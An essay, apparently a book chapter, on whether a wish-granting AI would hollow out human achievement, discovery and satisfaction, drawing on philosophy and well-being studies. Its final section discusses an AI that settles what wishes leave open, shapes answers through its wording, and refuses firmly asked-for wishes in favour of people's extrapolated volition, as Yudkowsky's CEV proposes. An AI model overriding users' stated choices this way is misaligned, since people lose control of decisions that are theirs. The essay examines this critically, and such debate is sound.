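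Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, replies that the argument conflates the claim that automation will remove some opportunities for achievement with the claim that it will leave fewer overall. The second claim does not follow from the first, because automation can also create opportunities.

Scripter's main example is an AI that diagnoses disease. Elite specialists might lose the distinction their rare skill gave them, but a doctor in a remote area could save patients she would previously have lost. Scripter calls this "achievement spread". The AI could also free her to spend more time on surgery or on comforting patients, which Scripter calls an "achievement swap". An economist told Scripter that a swap has already happened in economics. Statistical software took over difficult and tedious calculations, and economists now spend that time building models, which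 is also difficult but more enjoyable.

These replies depend on people having something difficult left to do. Scripter considers a healer who can cure any illness by touch, and a company that gives everyone the same power. Curing people would then be so easy that it might not be an achievement for anyone. Scripter does not think medical AI will have this effect in the near or middle term, because diagnosis is only one of a doctor's many challenging tasks. But a wish-granting AI would be much like the company's invention. The parent could have the child cured by asking, and no difficult part of medicine would be left for a doctor. Scripter's argument is therefore a good answer to fears about current automation but a poor one to the hollow-core critique, at least for tasks that people hand over completely.

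Scripter also doubts that the warehouse workers have lost much achievement. They still do hard physical work competently, so they meet Bradford's conditions, and the fastest picker of the week has achieved something. But they have lost control over how they work, which Scripter calls an "autonomy gap". An AI that grants wishes could likewise give people plenty of difficult tasks and still decide everything important for them.

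Some skills might disappear for economic reasons even though they remain difficult. Karlan discusses AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold. A biologist could still learn to work out the structures herself, and doing so would be an achievement. But universities paid for that expertise because other scientists needed the results, and they might not pay people to practice it for its own sake. A wish-granting AI could pay everyone's bills, so this obstacle would matter mainly before such an AI existed.

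### Why a substitute may not do

An optimist can accept that some achievements will be lost and point out that people also find meaning in family, sport, learning and volunteering. In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) argues that this does not show that people who lose their work can make up for the loss. The paper is about a period in which AI has taken many people's jobs but society still revolves around work.

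The argument is partly about society, because people who lose a job also lose colleagues, routines and standing. In a culture that admires employment, they may come to see themselves as failures. Free time also means something different to a person whose neighbours are all at work.

The other part concerns what has happened in a person's own life. Scripter draws on Bernard Williams's idea of a "ground project", an undertaking so closely tied to a person's existence that it gives her life much of its meaning. People build these projects over years. If the mathematician has organised thirty years around number theory, telling her that gardening is equally worthwhile does not help much. That may be true, but gardening has no place in her life yet, and she can't give it one by deciding to care about it. Scripter allows that people form new projects, and that some change quite suddenly, but others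 never manage it.

A wish-granting AI could presumably make her love gardening overnight. But if a project gives meaning partly because of its history, an implanted passion would lack the history that helped make her old one matter, at least at first. She might do better to ask for time to find a new interest herself.

This defence of the critic is more careful than the claim that human effort always matters, and it supports a narrower conclusion. Scripter grants that the link between work and meaning depends on psychology and social conditions, and that people who have never known work may have nothing to lament. A handloom weaver could have suffered the same loss when power looms arrived, so the loss doesn't depend on the new machine being intelligent. AI might differ by upending many people's projects at once. That would be a strong reason to introduce it slowly, but not evidence that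 the things it provides are meaningless.

### Discovery

Discovery is harder to replace than most work, because only one person or group can be first. In 1778 the German writer Gotthold Ephraim Lessing imagined God offering him a choice between all truth and a constant striving for truth, on condition that the striving would always lead him into error. Lessing said he would choose the striving. An AI that answers every question offers people the truth instead, and a reader who agrees with Lessing might think that the worse gift.

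Lessing valued the search itself rather than achievement in Bradford's sense, since someone who always goes wrong never produces the truth he is looking for. Scripter reports a related worry from the philosophers Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther, who argue that full automation would create "striving gaps". It is hard to strive seriously for a result that a machine will deliver anyway. The mathematician can still strive to find the proof herself, so her search need not become pointless. But a medical researcher who wants only a cure would have no reason to keep searching once the AI had one, and it would be monstrous for her to choose Lessing's left hand on behalf of her patients.

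The philosopher Lederman grew up thinking of discoveries as among the grand prizes of life, and his essay compares today's researchers with the last polar explorers. Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912, a month after Roald Amundsen, and was devastated to find Amundsen's flag there. That kind of exploration ends when there is nowhere left to see first, and Lederman thinks the exploration of ideas may be ending in the same way. He mentions the mathematician Terence Tao, who envisions machines proving thousands of theorems at once. If AI systems explore all the ideas, people can no longer live lives of discovery, and a pessimist may conclude that humanity has lost something it can never get back.

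Lederman resists this conclusion with a story about Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin. If it turned out that an alien had discovered it thousands of years earlier, we would not think Fleming's life any worse, because he relieved a great deal of suffering and the alien relieved none of it. Lederman concludes that a discovery's value lies in what it brings about, such as the discoverer's joy, understanding or the solution to a practical problem.

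The story does show that being first has little value in itself. But the alien didn't share its penicillin, and a wish-granting AI would. If an AI had given everyone penicillin in 1920, Fleming's discovery eight years later would have saved nobody. By Lederman's own standard, the AI would have taken away most of what made Fleming's discovery matter, even though patients would have been better off. The example is therefore a reply to pessimists who care about being first, but not to those who care about being useful.

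Lederman deals with usefulness separately. He accepts that work which meets other people's needs is good in itself, and that its end would be a real loss. Such work would end in what Bostrom calls a post-instrumental world, where nobody's effort is needed for any practical purpose. But Lederman denies that humanity would be worse off overall. He argues that most work is bad for the people who do it, and that love, friendship and new works of art could more than make up for its loss. He also finds it narcissistic to regret the end of disease because one can no longer be a hero, and this is a fair reply to a would-be rescuer who regrets that there are no more fires.

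Lederman judges that other goods would more than compensate, but he gives no way to measure this. One commenter on the essay thinks most people could not find meaning without goals beyond games. Lederman answers that academics may be unusually bad at finding meaning outside their jobs because they love their work so much. If he is right, the people who write about the hollowness of granted wishes are not representative of the people whose wishes would be granted.

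Lederman still feels dread, despite his answer to the pessimist. He compares the feeling to mourning the decline of the dialects in an Alpine valley where his wife's parents live. The villagers have words for every stage in the life of a chestnut, but young people no longer learn them. Few people there want to return to a time when they could not be sure of a meal, but they can still reasonably mourn the dialects, because mourning something does not require thinking that the world was better with it.

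Lederman also hopes that people will go on seeking understanding after AI systems have made the discoveries. Some truths, perhaps including those of mathematics, may be good to understand even if someone else understood them first. This gives the mathematician a reason to study the AI's proof. But Lederman admits that it does little to console him, because he was trained to produce knowledge and not just to acquire it.

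### Cures and care

A defence of achievement must not imply that we should turn down an AI's cure so that a doctor can have the satisfaction of finding one, and Bradford's does not. She says that difficulty is not the most valuable thing, and that obligations to others often give us stronger reasons than achievement does. Her example is someone who washes all her clothes by hand on a washboard, which is an achievement because it is difficult, though she probably has better things to do. Withholding a cure would be far worse than spending time this way. But a patient's life can outweigh a doctor's achievement without the achievement being worthless.

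Another objection is that many people live meaningful lives without great achievements and don't want any. Bradford answers that raising a family and maintaining good relationships are difficult, so they count as achievements too. This makes achievement much less elitist, but it seems to misidentify what makes family life valuable. A father whose baby sleeps well and rarely cries has an easier time than one whose baby is ill every month. He may have achieved less, but his relationship with his child need not be worse. If an AI made parenthood easier by curing colic, few parents would feel that it had taken away what they valued.

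An AI might also take over the care itself. According to Lederman, Bostrom imagines a robot that teaches a child better than her parents can and never loses patience with her. Parents who insisted on doing these things themselves might be putting their own wish to be needed ahead of the child's good. Lederman is not sure that Bostrom is right. Most everyday care meets small needs, and helping one another may be worth more than having a machine do it slightly better. Someone getting over flu may prefer a friend's soup to a better one from a robot, because she is glad her friend came round. This can be true even if the friend is not a good cook and the soup was easy to make.

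## Whether good feelings depend on one's own effort

Someone in bed with flu can enjoy a friend's soup without having done anything to earn it. A world in which an AI granted every wish might be full of pleasures like that. At twenty, the philosopher John Stuart Mill began to fear that such pleasures would not last.

### Mill's question

John Stuart Mill says in his *Autobiography* that from the age of fifteen he wanted to reform the world. He thought himself lucky to have this goal, because he could always make progress towards it but would never fully achieve it. In the autumn of 1826, feeling dull and listless, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the changes he hoped for happened at that instant. He knew at once that he would not. He had expected to find happiness in pursuing the goal, but the goal no longer appealed to him, and he could not see how he would ever care about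 the means again.

A wish-granting AI would raise nearly the same question for everyone, so Mill's answer seems to support the hollow-core critique. But he didn't specify who would bring the changes about. He would have had just as little left to do if his own articles had persuaded Parliament to pass every reform at once. He was also depressed when he answered. Even music, which he had loved since childhood, gave him no relief that winter, so he was a poor judge of whether he would enjoy seeing the world reformed.

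Mill blamed his unhappiness on his habit of analysing everything rather than on a lack of effort. His teachers had used praise and blame to make him associate pleasure with good causes, and he came to believe that analysis had worn these artificial associations away. He also thought he had become indifferent to distinction because he had won some before he learned to want it badly. If he was right, an AI that granted wishes before people had time to form them might spoil some of the pleasure. But this was one of several guesses he made about himself as a young man.

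As he recovered, Mill concluded that people find happiness only when they aim at something else, such as other people's happiness or an art they pursue for its own sake: "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so." This makes happiness a by-product in Elster's sense. A person who wished simply to be happy and kept checking whether the wish had come true might never find that it had. The parent of a sick child would not have this problem, because they are thinking about the child.

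Mill also wondered, more broadly, whether pleasures would stop being pleasures if reformers succeeded and everyone was free and comfortable, with no struggle or hardship to sustain them. In 1828 he read Wordsworth's poems, which gave him a joy in nature and in shared human feeling that had nothing to do with struggle. He thought every improvement in people's lives would make this joy richer, so he rejected his earlier fear. However, he had gone back to working for reform by then, and he never had to rely on this joy alone.

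### Seligman's warning

Martin Seligman, a founder of positive psychology, the study of what makes lives go well, warned in *Authentic Happiness* (2002) that positive emotion cut off from the exercise of character leads to emptiness, inauthenticity and depression. He thought that people who rely on shortcuts to joy and comfort could starve spiritually in the midst of great wealth. A wish-granting AI would be an extreme example of such a shortcut.

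His warning combines three claims that need different kinds of support. Psychologists can test the causal claim that effort produces satisfaction and that people who make no effort end up feeling empty. The fittingness claim is that some emotions are fitting only towards what a person has done herself. No experiment could settle this, because it is about whether a feeling matches its object, not who has the feeling. The worth claim is that unearned happiness is inauthentic or worth less than earned happiness, even if the two feel the same.

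*Eudaemonia, the Good Life* (Seligman, 2004) describes three kinds of happy life. The pleasant life has as many positive emotions as possible. The good life means using one's greatest strengths, which produces "flow", a state of absorption in which time seems to stop. Seligman's example is a supermarket bagger who disliked her job until she used her talent for dealing with people to make each customer's visit more enjoyable. In the meaningful life, people use their strengths to serve something larger than themselves. Seligman thinks bridge players and stamp collectors can have plenty of flow and still worry, as they get older, that they are only fidgeting until they die.

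One of Seligman's own results fits awkwardly with his warning. About 300 people made a "gratitude visit", in which they wrote a 300-word tribute to someone they had never properly thanked for helping them, then read it aloud to that person. Seligman says this made people lastingly happier and less depressed than a placebo exercise did, though he gives no figures. Gratitude is a response to what someone else has done. Writing the tribute and making the visit do take some character, as Seligman could reply, but people can show that character after receiving the gift, and they need not have earned the gift to benefit from it.

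### Effort and the things people make

The best-known evidence for the causal claim is *The IKEA Effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2012), in which people assembled flat-pack storage boxes, folded origami frogs and cranes, or built small Lego sets, and then bid their own money for the results. In most of the experiments, a participant who bid at least as much as a randomly drawn price paid that price and kept the item, so nobody gained by bidding less than the item was worth to them. The Lego builders bid against a partner instead.

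| Item | Participants | Average bid by people who made the item | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage box | 52 | $0.78 | $0.48 from people who received the same box ready-made |
| Origami | 106 | $0.23 | $0.05 from other people for the same origami |
| Lego set | 118 | $0.84 | $0.42 from the same people for their partner's set |
| Storage box, second experiment | 39 | $1.46 | $0.59 from people who had to stop before the last two steps |

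Work alone was not enough to produce the effect. When people built a Lego set and then took it apart, they bid $0.43 for it and $0.29 for their partner's, a difference that could easily be chance. Norton and colleagues conclude that working on something makes people value it more only when they finish the job, probably because finishing makes them feel competent.

The critic needs effort to make a thing worth more, but the origami experiments show only that effort makes people think it is worth more. People who folded frogs and cranes bid almost as much for their own work as others bid for expertly made origami, which fetched $0.27. In a further test, 14 students folded cranes and guessed that the average student would pay $0.21 for them, slightly more than they had bid themselves. Other people had offered about five cents for amateur origami, so the folders were probably overrating their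 work. If effort makes people overrate things, someone who feels less excited about a finished gift may simply be seeing it more accurately.

The experiments also had no group for whom a stranger finished the last two steps. That comparison would be the most useful here because it is closer to getting help from an AI. The items were cheap and took little time to make, so we cannot tell whether the results would hold for a theorem that took four years to prove.

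Even if satisfaction requires effort, it may require much less than the critic supposes, because very little work may be enough to make people feel that something is theirs. Norton and colleagues recount that when instant cake mixes appeared in the 1950s, American housewives resisted them because they made baking too easy. Manufacturers changed the recipe so that the cook had to add an egg, and the mixes became more popular, though probably for several reasons. If adding an egg is enough, an AI could leave people one small step in every wish it grants. Bradford would not count the cake as an achievement, but the cook might be just as pleased with it.

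### Why effort adds value

*The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) reviews evidence that people and other animals both avoid effort and value it. When two options offer the same reward, animals usually learn to choose the easier one, and people often accept a smaller reward to avoid hard work. But people value money more, save more of it and share less when they worked for it than when it was a windfall. Donors give more to a cancer charity when raising the money involves a five-mile run instead of a picnic.

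Effort has similar effects on animals that presumably have no idea of achievement. Rats prefer food that they had to work hard for, and researchers have found comparable results in pigeons, starlings and even locusts. One explanation is that hard work leaves the animal in a worse state, so the same food seems better by contrast. If human satisfaction partly works this way, effort does improve a reward, much as hunger improves a meal, but few people think they should go hungry to enjoy their meals more.

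Another explanation is that animals learn to like effort because it usually comes before a reward. In experiments that Inzlicht and colleagues describe, students and children rewarded for hard tasks later persisted longer at unrelated tasks than those rewarded for easy ones. A wish-granting AI would break this connection by giving rewards whether or not people worked. Children who grew up with it might never learn to enjoy effort. They might not miss it either, but adults who had already learned to enjoy effort probably would.

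People also differ a good deal in how much they enjoy thinking hard, so we should not expect a world of granted wishes to feel equally flat to everyone. Boredom might be a more general problem, since people sometimes choose a harder task because the easy one is dull. But Inzlicht and colleagues point out that an equally easy task can relieve boredom if it is more novel. An AI might therefore be able to keep people interested without making them work.

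The review aims to correct what it calls a blind spot in theories that treat effort only as a burden. It gathers many cases in which effort adds value, but it does not estimate how often the added value outweighs the burden. We would need that estimate to decide whether people who got everything without effort would be less satisfied overall.

### Winning the lottery

A lottery prize is one of the closest things to a granted wish in ordinary life, because the winner did nothing to earn the money except buy a ticket. If Seligman's warning applied to money, big winners should feel emptier and more depressed over the years.

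Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, tested this by surveying Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draws. They compared people within groups in which chance alone decided how much each person won. In one lottery, for example, they matched each large-prize winner with four non-winners of the same sex and age who had held the same number of tickets. They published their analysis plan before seeing the answers. Of the people they approached, 69 per cent responded, for a total of 3,362. These players had won about $277 million in total.

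| Measure | Effect of each $100,000 won, in standard deviations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with personal finances | +0.067 | 0.012 |
| Satisfaction with life overall | +0.037 | 0.014 |
| Happiness | +0.016 | 0.014 |
| Mental health | +0.013 | 0.016 |

A standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread. For life satisfaction it was 1.93 points on a scale from 0 to 10, so $100,000 raised the average answer by about 0.07 points. The effect was small, but the researchers found no sign that it faded. The effects on happiness and mental health were too small to distinguish from zero, though the standard errors make serious harm unlikely. At the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval, $100,000 would worsen mental health by less than 0.02 standard deviations.

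The money improved winners' judgements of their lives more than their feelings, which a critic could take as a sign that the gift was hollow. The study also compares its results with the relationship between income and well-being in the general population, where most income is presumably earned. If each prize is treated as spread over many years, the effect on life satisfaction is about as large as that relationship would predict, but the effects on happiness and mental health are only about a third as large as predicted. Perhaps earned money makes people happier than unearned money does. But it is at least as likely that cheerful, healthy people find it easier to earn a high income, in which case we can learn little about earning from the comparison.

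The winners' lives also remained fairly ordinary. They cut back on work only modestly and spent their winnings slowly. A prize let them stop worrying about money, but they still had to do things like raising children or writing a novel themselves. The survey asked about satisfaction with work, where we might expect unearned wealth to have an effect, but half the respondents left that question blank, probably because they had retired. The study is strong evidence against the idea that a large unearned benefit makes people miserable, but much weaker evidence about people who no longer need to do anything.

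### Working with an AI

Experiments with current AI systems are more relevant than lotteries in one respect, because the AI helps with the work itself. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with a total of 3,562 participants. They did common office tasks, such as writing a Facebook post, drafting an email or reviewing a subordinate's performance. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and then did the next one alone.

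People did better work with the AI, but the improvement disappeared when they went back to working alone. Their intrinsic motivation, or interest in the work for its own sake, also fell by 11 per cent, and their boredom rose by 20 per cent, according to Fortune (2025).

The drop came when people moved from working with the AI to working without it, so it doesn't prove that AI help makes work hollow. Perhaps writing an email alone feels tedious to someone who has just seen a chatbot do it in seconds. People with a wish-granting AI would not usually go back to working alone unless they chose to.

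Wu and colleagues also found that people felt more in control but more bored when they returned to solo work. Control rose as enjoyment fell, although critics of granted wishes often assume that control and satisfaction go together. The tasks were short and chosen by the researchers, though, and people might feel quite differently about regaining control of something they cared about.

Other research suggests that people's feelings about AI help depend on which part of the work they keep. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports that writers can be less satisfied and produce worse work if they have only a passive role in the early creative stage. More skilled writers may be affected more. This fits Hirji's view that the value of an achievement can depend on creativity as well as effort. According to studies cited in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective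 Work Well-Being*, employees find their work more meaningful when they take part in decisions with an AI and remain accountable for the results.

Some findings are more favourable to AI. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* links working with AI to greater engagement among employees, partly because they find the work meaningful and feel more confident in their creativity. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites experiments in which AI-assisted teaching increased students' motivation compared with conventional teaching. But a student with a good AI tutor still has to learn the material, so these results are about help that makes people more capable, not help that replaces their work. They suggest that the mathematician would enjoy being taught by the AI, but they don't show whether she would enjoy receiving its proof.

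These experiments can't show how people would feel if a superintelligence granted their wishes. The participants all lived in a society where people have to work for most of what they want and admire those who work hard. A person who feels flat after receiving help today may be comparing herself with colleagues who managed without it, and nobody would have such colleagues if the AI helped everyone. The participants all received the same help, whereas a superintelligence could notice that one person was getting bored and adjust its help. The experiments also can't show whether people's feelings were fitting.

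### Which feelings fit

To fear something is to take it to be dangerous, so fear of a stuffed bear does not fit, however strong it is. A feeling can also be useful without fitting. If a manager expects his staff to laugh at his jokes, they have a good reason to laugh, but this does not make the jokes funny. Similarly, pride may be pleasant and encourage someone to work harder, and still not fit.

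People are proud of something when they take it to reflect well on them, even if they didn't do it themselves. Parents are proud of their children, and football fans are proud of a team they have never played for. The mathematician could be proud that human beings built an AI clever enough to prove her theorem, as someone might be proud of a moon landing. If she posed the problem, she could be proud of that too. But pride in having proved the theorem is fitting only if she proved it. The fittingness claim is therefore true of pride in having done something, and of the satisfaction of having done a job well.

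Some painful feelings also depend on one's own actions. Remorse is fitting only when a person has done something wrong herself. A surgeon who makes a fatal mistake has to live with it, but if an AI performed every operation, surgeons would make no more such mistakes. Handing work to an AI would therefore take away opportunities for pride, but it would also spare people some remorse.

Most of the other feelings that people hope to have when a wish comes true do not depend on their own doing.

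| Feeling | What it fits | Whether it fits when an AI grants the wish |
|---|---|---|
| Pride in an accomplishment | Something the person did well | No |
| Relief | A danger or worry that has passed | Yes |
| Gratitude | A benefit that someone else gave out of goodwill | Only if the AI has goodwill, or if the thanks go to its makers |
| Awe | Something vast or extraordinary | Yes, if the thing is extraordinary |
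| Love | The person one loves | Yes |

If the parent had found the cure, they might also feel proud, which would make their joy more complicated, but their relief would be no more appropriate than it already is.

Gratitude fits only when someone else has acted, because people cannot owe themselves thanks for a kindness. If an AI cares about the child it cures, the parent can thank it as she would thank a doctor. If it has no goodwill at all, thanking it may be more like thanking the rain for ending a drought. Even then, the parent can be as glad of the cure as a farmer is of the rain.

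People can feel awe at a mountain without any training, but a proof can be extraordinary in ways that only a trained mathematician would notice. Someone else could hear that it was magnificent and feel nothing. Effort matters here because it enables a person to feel awe, not because it makes the awe fitting. The AI could teach people to appreciate the proof without their having to discover it first.

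Love is a fitting response to a person rather than to an accomplishment. Parents love a newborn who has done nothing yet, and they do not have to earn the right to feel that way. The shy man who wants his neighbour to love him may be delighted if she does, and his delight is fitting as long as her love is real. It would not be fitting if the AI had only made her act as though she loved him.

The critic could accept all this and still say that pride matters most, and for some people it may. An athlete who wins by default because her rival is ill might be relieved and grateful for the medal, yet feel cheated of the chance to earn it. The mathematician would probably feel the same way, but the parent of the sick child would not. For a wish like the parent's, the absence of pride is no reason to think the joy is hollow.

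### Whether happiness has to be earned

The claim that unearned happiness is inauthentic can mean several things. It may mean that the happiness rests on a false belief, as in the experience machine, but the parent is right that the child has recovered. It may mean that the feeling is not really the person's own because somebody else put it there, but an AI that cures a child changes the child's body and leaves the parent to react naturally. If the claim means only that the person did nothing to deserve the happiness, it is hard to see why that would make it inauthentic. As Mill recovered, he found that he could enjoy books, conversation and sunshine again, and his enjoyment of the sunshine was genuine even though he had not earned it.

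A critic could say that unearned happiness is worth less, without calling it inauthentic. Hurka mentions the view that a vicious person's pleasure has no value, which gives this claim some support. But someone who has done nothing to earn happiness isn't necessarily undeserving of it. A baby who laughs at a puppet hasn't earned that happiness, and few people would think the baby's laughter is worth less than that of an adult who has worked hard all week.

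The worth claim is more plausible when it is about a whole life. If a man had been given all his happiness and had never done anything for himself or anyone else, many people would think his life lacked something important. Seligman would say that it had pleasure but neither strengths nor meaning. That doesn't make the man's happiness fake, because each of his pleasures may be as good as anyone's even if his life lacks other things that matter. In that case, adding those things would help him, but taking away his pleasures would not.

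### Supplying the feeling directly

An AI that understood the brain well enough could change people's feelings as well as the world around them. If people need effort to be satisfied only because of how their brains work, the AI could adjust their brains so that they were just as satisfied without effort. This is the strongest reply to the causal claim that good feelings depend on one's own effort, and it would work even if every experiment on effort had supported that claim.

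Seligman thinks there will probably be drugs that produce pleasure, and perhaps positive emotion in general. He doubts there will be an interesting one for flow, and he thinks a drug for meaning is impossible. His argument about flow relies on a story about his teacher Julian Jaynes's pet lizard. The lizard was starving because it refused every food Jaynes offered. Then Jaynes happened to put part of a newspaper on top of his ham sandwich, and the lizard leapt up, shredded the paper and ate the sandwich. Seligman concludes that lizards have to hunt before they can eat, and that people likewise have to use their strengths before they can reach flow.

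The story shows at most that one lizard's appetite depended on hunting. A superintelligence might find the part of the lizard's brain that linked hunting with eating and make it hungry without the newspaper. It might also give people the absorbed feeling of flow while they sat in a chair. If flow is just a feeling, then Seligman's doubt is a prediction about what drugs can do, and it could turn out to be wrong once technology is advanced enough.

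His claim about meaning is different, because no drug could make it true that a person had used her strengths to serve something larger than herself, though a drug might easily make her feel as if she had. Drugs cannot provide meaning, as he defines it, for the same reason that an AI cannot fulfil a mathematician's wish to prove a theorem herself by proving it for her. In both cases the person has to do the thing herself, so better drugs or more knowledge about the brain would not help.

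The same distinction applies to pride. The AI could give the mathematician a feeling of accomplishment whenever it finished a proof for her. This might feel exactly like the pride of finding the proof herself, and she would then no longer feel empty. But the pride would still not fit, because she did not find the proof. Making the feeling stronger would not change this, just as stronger fear would not make the stuffed bear dangerous. If the AI also made her believe that she had found the proof, her pride would seem fitting to her, but it would still not fit and would also rest on a false belief.

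A hedonist will ask why it should matter whether a pleasant feeling fits what it is about. One answer is that people use pride to learn what they are good at, and someone who felt proud of everything could learn nothing from it. A wish-granting AI could make this harmless, since she would no longer need to know her strengths to get what she wanted. The other answer is that many people want to be proud *of* something, and would not accept the feeling alone. A hedonist can reply that these people are mistaken about what is good for them, but an AI that supplied only the feeling would still not have granted their wish.

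Engineered feelings can fit. Suppose the parent has been depressed for so long that she feels nothing when the child recovers. If the AI treats her depression and she then feels overjoyed, her joy fits, because the child really is well. The AI has restored her ability to respond to good news. If the AI had instead set her to feel overjoyed that day whatever happened, her joy would match the recovery only by coincidence, because she would have felt the same if the child had died.

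An AI could therefore greatly improve people's feelings without making those feelings unfitting. It could relieve depression, teach people to notice more of what is beautiful, and help them take good things for granted less often. Someone who had always found mathematics dull might come to feel real awe at the proof. But the AI could not make it fitting for people to be proud of work they had not done, so if they wanted to feel fitting pride in their work, it would have to leave them some work to do.

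Mill's case falls on the permissible side. He had wanted the reforms for other people's sake, so if they had all come about in 1826, joy would have been fitting, whoever had achieved them. He answered "No!" because he was depressed, not because he had seen something new about the reforms. He later called Wordsworth's poems "a medicine" for his state of mind. A pill that let him care about other people's happiness again would have helped him in the same way.

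## Who decides when an AI interprets and grants the wishes

Mill could have asked for such a pill, or an AI could have noticed his depression and treated it before he thought of asking. He would have recovered either way, but the decision would have been his only if he had asked. Even an AI that means well and never grants a wish wrongly can end up making most of the decisions. It has to fill in whatever a wish leaves open, it may act on what people would want after more thought rather than what they ask for, and it can stop helping whenever it thinks best.

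### What a wish leaves open

A parent who wishes for a sick child to recover has not said whether the recovery should take a night or a month, whether the child should remember the illness, or whether the AI should also prevent the nearsightedness the child would otherwise develop at age ten. Most parents would never think of these questions, so the AI has to answer them.

The parent's choice of one wish out of eight can carry three bits of information. If the AI can then grant that wish in 1,024 ways, its choice can carry ten (log₂ 1,024 = 10). By this count, the AI settles more of the outcome than the parent does. But bits don't measure how much the possibilities matter, and the parent would happily leave all ten bits to the AI in exchange for a healthy child.

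Human helpers fill in details too. A surgeon decides exactly where to cut, but she can explain the options to the patient, and another surgeon can check her work. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that a superintelligence would probably have options that nobody could have dreamed of and that barely fit human concepts. No human can give an example of such an option, so he imagines humans who serve ants. In seven short memoirs, these humans describe what they do for the ants under different rules.

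| What the humans do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Only tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | Ants die in large numbers, and the humans have no idea why |
| Whatever gives them the satisfaction of killing an anteater near a colony | They farm anteaters and release them beside the ants |
| The usual tasks, with science in their free time | They identify a deadly fungus but go on as before while colonies collapse |
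| Give the ants information but never act themselves | They cannot explain infection to an ant, and the fungus spreads |
| Act on their own theories, but only in ways that ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse |
| Anything that leaves the ant hill as it is | Laboratories on other planets protect the ants, which can never leave Earth |
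| Whatever they think ants would want if ants understood more | Engineers work on sending some ants travelling at close to the speed of light |

The humans can defeat the fungus only if they are allowed to do things that no ant could understand, which leaves the humans to decide. In the last memoir, a council studies the ants' behaviour and debates what they would want. Conitzer doubts that this question always has an answer, because an ant that could understand space travel would be a very different creature. If the council decided just to maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, he thinks that choice would reflect the council's own view of what is good for ants more than anything the ants want.

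People may not be as far below a superintelligence as ants are below us. Conitzer considers whether people could learn to understand any option that matters, given enough time and help from the AI. He is not confident that they could, partly because physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum theory after a hundred years. But a parent who wishes for a sick child to be cured does not need to understand the cure, since anyone can recognise a healthy child. The ant analogy is more worrying for a wish like "make the future go well", because what would count as granting it depends on possibilities that nobody has thought of.

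The AI could explain as much as it can and then ask. But it might foresee that the parent would accept a treatment if it mentioned the risks first and refuse if it mentioned them last. Doctors influence patients in this way too, usually without knowing it. An AI that knows which answer each wording will produce chooses the answer when it chooses the wording. It could ask in several ways and act only if the answer stays the same. If the answer keeps changing, the parent probably has no settled preference.

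Sometimes there is no best answer. In her December 2025 Vox essay *The 2,000-year-old debate that reveals AI's biggest problem*, Sigal Samuel gives the example of a woman who wants to become both a nun and a mother. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such decisions hard choices and thinks a person has to commit herself to one option, because more information would not show that it was better. Joe Edelman, who researches how to align AI with what people value, wants AI systems to recognise hard choices and say "I don't know". Samuel worries that they would then fall silent on everything important. Chang says they probably would, and that this is what we want.

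An AI like this would leave the woman's decision to her because it had no better answer. But the parent may not know there is a hard choice to make. If one treatment would leave the child slightly bolder and another slightly kinder, an AI that picked one would have made the choice without anyone noticing.

### What people would want if they knew more

An AI could also try to fill the gaps in a wish by working out what the person would say if she understood more. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts with an easy case. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B. Hardly anyone would object to giving him box B.

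Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should do something similar for all of humanity. It would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, and it would act where these wishes agreed. The strong, clear wish of 10 per cent of people might outweigh the weak, confused wish of 60 per cent, so this would not be a majority vote. He meant the procedure only as a starting point that the AI would use to find out what people wanted to replace it with, and he warned that he might scrap the idea within a year.

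He uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain a volition to the actual person. Fred would agree about the diamond at once, so the distance is short. At medium distance, he would need a long education before he agreed. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but tells himself that he is protecting other people. He also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less. The AI would conclude that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve. At long distance, Fred could not understand his own volition at all.

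Yudkowsky thinks people who help their friends should stay close to what those friends say they want. If Fred has heard the argument against his choice and still disagrees, his friend should accept his decision, because humans guess badly at what others would want and are too fond of interfering for someone's own good. But Yudkowsky does not apply this rule to genies. If a genie warned Fred that his wish was dangerous and then granted it because he angrily insisted, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between that and shooting him. So an AI that followed people's volitions might refuse some of the things they most firmly asked for.

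The wiser person whose wishes the AI follows may be nothing like the person who made the wish. Philosophers have raised this objection to theories that define a person's good as whatever she would want if she were fully informed. In the 1990s, Connie Rosati argued that taking in all that information might change a person so much that her actual self would have no reason to accept the informed version as an authority. A version of the mathematician who knew all of mathematics might find her theorem too trivial to bother with. If the AI then ignored the theorem, it would be serving that version of her instead of the woman who made the wish.

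Peter Railton had already suggested asking instead what the informed person would want her actual self to want. The informed mathematician might remember how much the theorem once meant to her and want her younger self to have the chance to prove it. This helps, but it depends on how well she remembers. Many adults choosing presents for their own sixth birthday would pick something sensible, having forgotten what they wanted at six.

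The AI would also have to decide how the imagined person becomes wiser. A young man might want one kind of life after ten years in a monastery and another after ten years in a physics department, and he could reasonably call either result wisdom. Yudkowsky calls this kind of unpredictability "spread" and says that the AI should leave options open where the future depends on decisions people have not yet made. But to measure spread, the AI first needs some idea of which experiences teach people something and which merely change them.

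Yudkowsky suggested that the AI should need much more agreement to steer people towards something than to stop them from doing something. If our distant future selves would probably love cheesecake for reasons we cannot understand, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, though it might stop us from destroying any. (Before he published the essay, he decided that this rule should not be part of the AI's starting procedure.) The rule would limit what our distant selves could do to us, but the AI could still stop the mathematician from publishing her proof for reasons nobody could explain to her.

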